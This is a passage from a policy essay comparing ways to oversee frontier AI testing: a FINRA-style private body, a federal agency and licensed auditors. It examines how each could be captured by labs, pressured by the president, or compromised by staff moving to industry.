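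The body would probably have to pay them for that year. If it employed 200 engineers at $1 million each and 10% left annually for labs they had tested, full pay during the wait would cost $20 million a year. That is affordable, but some researchers would refuse to join because a year away from frontier work is a long time in AI. The study of SEC lawyers is another reason for caution, since those who later joined specialist defense firms had generally been tougher while at the SEC. The CFR proposal would make evaluation a profession with stable careers and scholarships, so that people do not treat it as "a waystation to frontier company employment". This would address the cause more directly than a ban, but it would take years to work.

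Moves from labs to the regulator create a similar conflict. Thomas would let labs lend employees to the committees that draft rules, because those employees know how current models work. An employee who expects to return to the lab in six months has a reason to draft rules the lab would accept. The regulator could have these employees explain the technology but keep them out of the final drafting.

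Publishing results would help outsiders notice leniency, whatever its cause. The Cato Institute's article *Congress Cannot Copy-Paste FINRA for AI* recommends public measures of evaluators' performance and audits of one evaluator by another. For each model, the body could publish its verdict, the main evidence, any dissent among the testers and any information that the lab refused to provide. It would have to withhold details that could help an attacker. The CFR proposal is to publish ratings, give the full findings only to the lab, and classify details of dangerous abilities. A lenient body could then classify anything embarrassing, so someone outside it would need to check what it kept secret.

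Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned on the podcast that labs tend to start training their models for a test as soon as they have to pass it. Labs can also run a published test privately and submit a model only when they know it will pass. The body would therefore have to keep some of its questions secret and change them often. She added that when an examiner announces that a model has passed, the public takes that to mean the model is safe.

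A regulator can start work before the science is settled. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over the safety of new drugs in 1938, a decade before the first well-known modern randomized trial. That timeline contradicts Tabassi, who contrasted AI with medicine by saying randomized trials were more or less settled when the agency began. Still, a lenient examiner is harder to catch where the science leaves room for judgment, so an AI body would need its safeguards most in its first years.

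### One body, several bodies or none

The CFR authors think a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they want to split its work. One organization would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it would take no money from AI companies. The labs would pay for shared testing tools, and separate institutions with a record of public service would evaluate the models. The authors suggest pairing an institution such as RAND, which does classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This split would stop a lab from funding the people who decide how hard its tests are.

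Accounting offers a precedent for the first part. As Gadinis recounts, the profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club until the SEC refused to recognize its rules. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments. Even with this separation, the board gave in to outside pressure in October 2008, when it hurriedly relaxed a rule on valuing financial assets after European politicians demanded it.

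Neutral funding for AI standards would also be hard to find. Some of METR's philanthropic supporters have connections to people who invested in Anthropic, and government money brings political influence. The levy on computing would not qualify under the CFR paper's rule, because much of the money would come from companies that develop AI. A mix of sources might be the best available option.

The Cato Institute would instead divide the work by risk among a network of small private bodies, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. This plan addresses the supervising agency's lack of expertise better than Thomas's does, because a biologist in a health agency is more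 likely to notice a weak biological test than a lawyer at the SEC.

But the plan could make the choice of evaluator a problem again, because Cato wants evaluators to compete and admits that Congress would have to prevent labs from shopping for the most lenient one. Some dangers also don't clearly belong to any one agency. A model escaping its developer's control, for example, is not a health problem and is only partly a cybersecurity problem, and Cato does not say which agency would supervise tests for it.

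Cato's reason for splitting the body is partly constitutional. Congress generally cannot give private organizations coercive power without government supervision, and the more power a body has over a lab, the closer that supervision has to be. Cato would leave decisions to penalize a lab or block a model with a federal agency, or delay their effect until the agency had reviewed them. Hoefer would similarly let a private body test models and recommend action, while a federal agency, perhaps the Commerce Department, approved or rewrote the rules and reviewed serious penalties before they took effect.

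Stronger supervision should make it harder for the labs to capture the body, but the constitutional argument for it mainly protects companies from harsh decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules. A lab could make a similar argument in court if an AI body blocked its model, but if the body approved a dangerous model, the people at risk would have no obvious claim. To guard against leniency, Congress would have to go further than the courts require and let the supervising agency reopen approvals as well as penalties.

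The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, rejects the whole model. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law through officials who were not appointed as the Constitution requires, and that an AI version would do the same. The foundation made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Opponents of the model have had limited success so far. According to the Washington Examiner article, a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA in April 2026. If Morgan's argument prevailed, the government would have to appoint the officials who exercised the AI regulator's main powers, which would weaken the labs' influence over them and increase the president's.

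### A federal agency or licensed auditors

A tax-funded federal agency would have no industry governors and would not depend on the labs for money. For critics who worry mainly about FINRA's funding and board, that would be a clear improvement. The agency would still have to persuade people to turn down much higher pay at a lab.

Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency industry funding, high salaries and fast procedures, but he argues that it never has. That is too strong on funding, because the OCC already charges banks for their supervision. He is more convincing on pay, because some financial regulators can pay above the normal government scale, but nowhere near $1 million for an engineer.

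A federal agency also has a conflict of its own. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies for 90 years, according to Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal* (2026). In a separate case, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Gadinis concludes that every other federal agency now answers to the White House, but Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* notes that the ruling was expressly about the trade commission, though its reasoning could extend to other agencies, including the SEC.

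A president may want a model released because it would help the economy before an election, or held back because its developer is a political opponent. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) gives two examples of such discretion. After Anthropic refused certain contract terms in February 2026, the defense secretary labeled it a supply-chain risk and tried to stop military contractors from doing business with it. A federal court blocked the move. In June the Commerce Department issued the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, without publishing a standard that the models had failed.

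In both examples the government was harsh to one lab, though it had reason to worry about models that help with cyberattacks. The same discretion also allows favoritism. Wilf-Townsend warns that a few dominant AI companies could trade political support for lenient treatment, then use the profits to buy more political support. An agency head whom the president can fire at will would find it hard to refuse such a deal.

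Thomas sees this as an argument for his design, because the president could not fire the board of a private body. The protection is only partial, because the supervising agency could veto new governors, refuse to approve the budget and write its own rules, and the president could fire the agency's head for not using those powers. Interference would take time and would probably leave a public record.

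Licensed private auditors are the other main alternative. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes a network of accredited testers who would report to CAISI, and the government would decide how to respond to their findings. Auditors that lost their independence would lose their accreditation, though Freedman acknowledges that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that develops and promotes AI governance policies. States have begun to adopt similar ideas. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut created a pilot program for approved verifiers.

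The greatest danger is that a lab would choose and pay its own auditor, as under the September accord. The threat of losing a license is also weak if the government has few replacements. If there were only three competent auditors, removing one would increase the other two's work by half, and the labs would complain about delays. Thomas argues in his April article that the government would need to run its own tests to know whether auditors' results are valid, which would duplicate much of their work. Repeating only a random sample of the tests would take less work, but the government would still need skilled testers.

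| Source of the conflict | AI body under Thomas's design | Federal agency | Licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab could withhold money | Unlikely, because of the levy | Unlikely | Likely if the lab hires the auditor, unlikely with a common fund |
| Labs vote on the rules | Yes, as a minority | No, but they can lobby | No, if the government writes the standards |
| Staff may want jobs at the labs | Yes | Yes, and lower pay makes this worse | Yes |
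| The president can interfere | Through the supervising agency | Directly, by firing its head | Through licenses and enforcement |
| Release dates create pressure | On staff and governors | On officials and the White House | On auditors, and on the officials who act on their reports |

Judged only on these conflicts, auditors assigned at random and paid through a levy would do better than Thomas's body, because the labs would have no votes. Auditors hired by the labs would do much worse. A federal agency would offer the most protection against the labs' money but the least against pressure from the president. Wilf-Townsend warns that a badly designed system of private auditors could be worse than a well-structured public agency.

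The auditors would still depend on the government to act. A president who wanted a model released could ignore a critical report, although that would be politically harder if the law required the auditor to publish it first.
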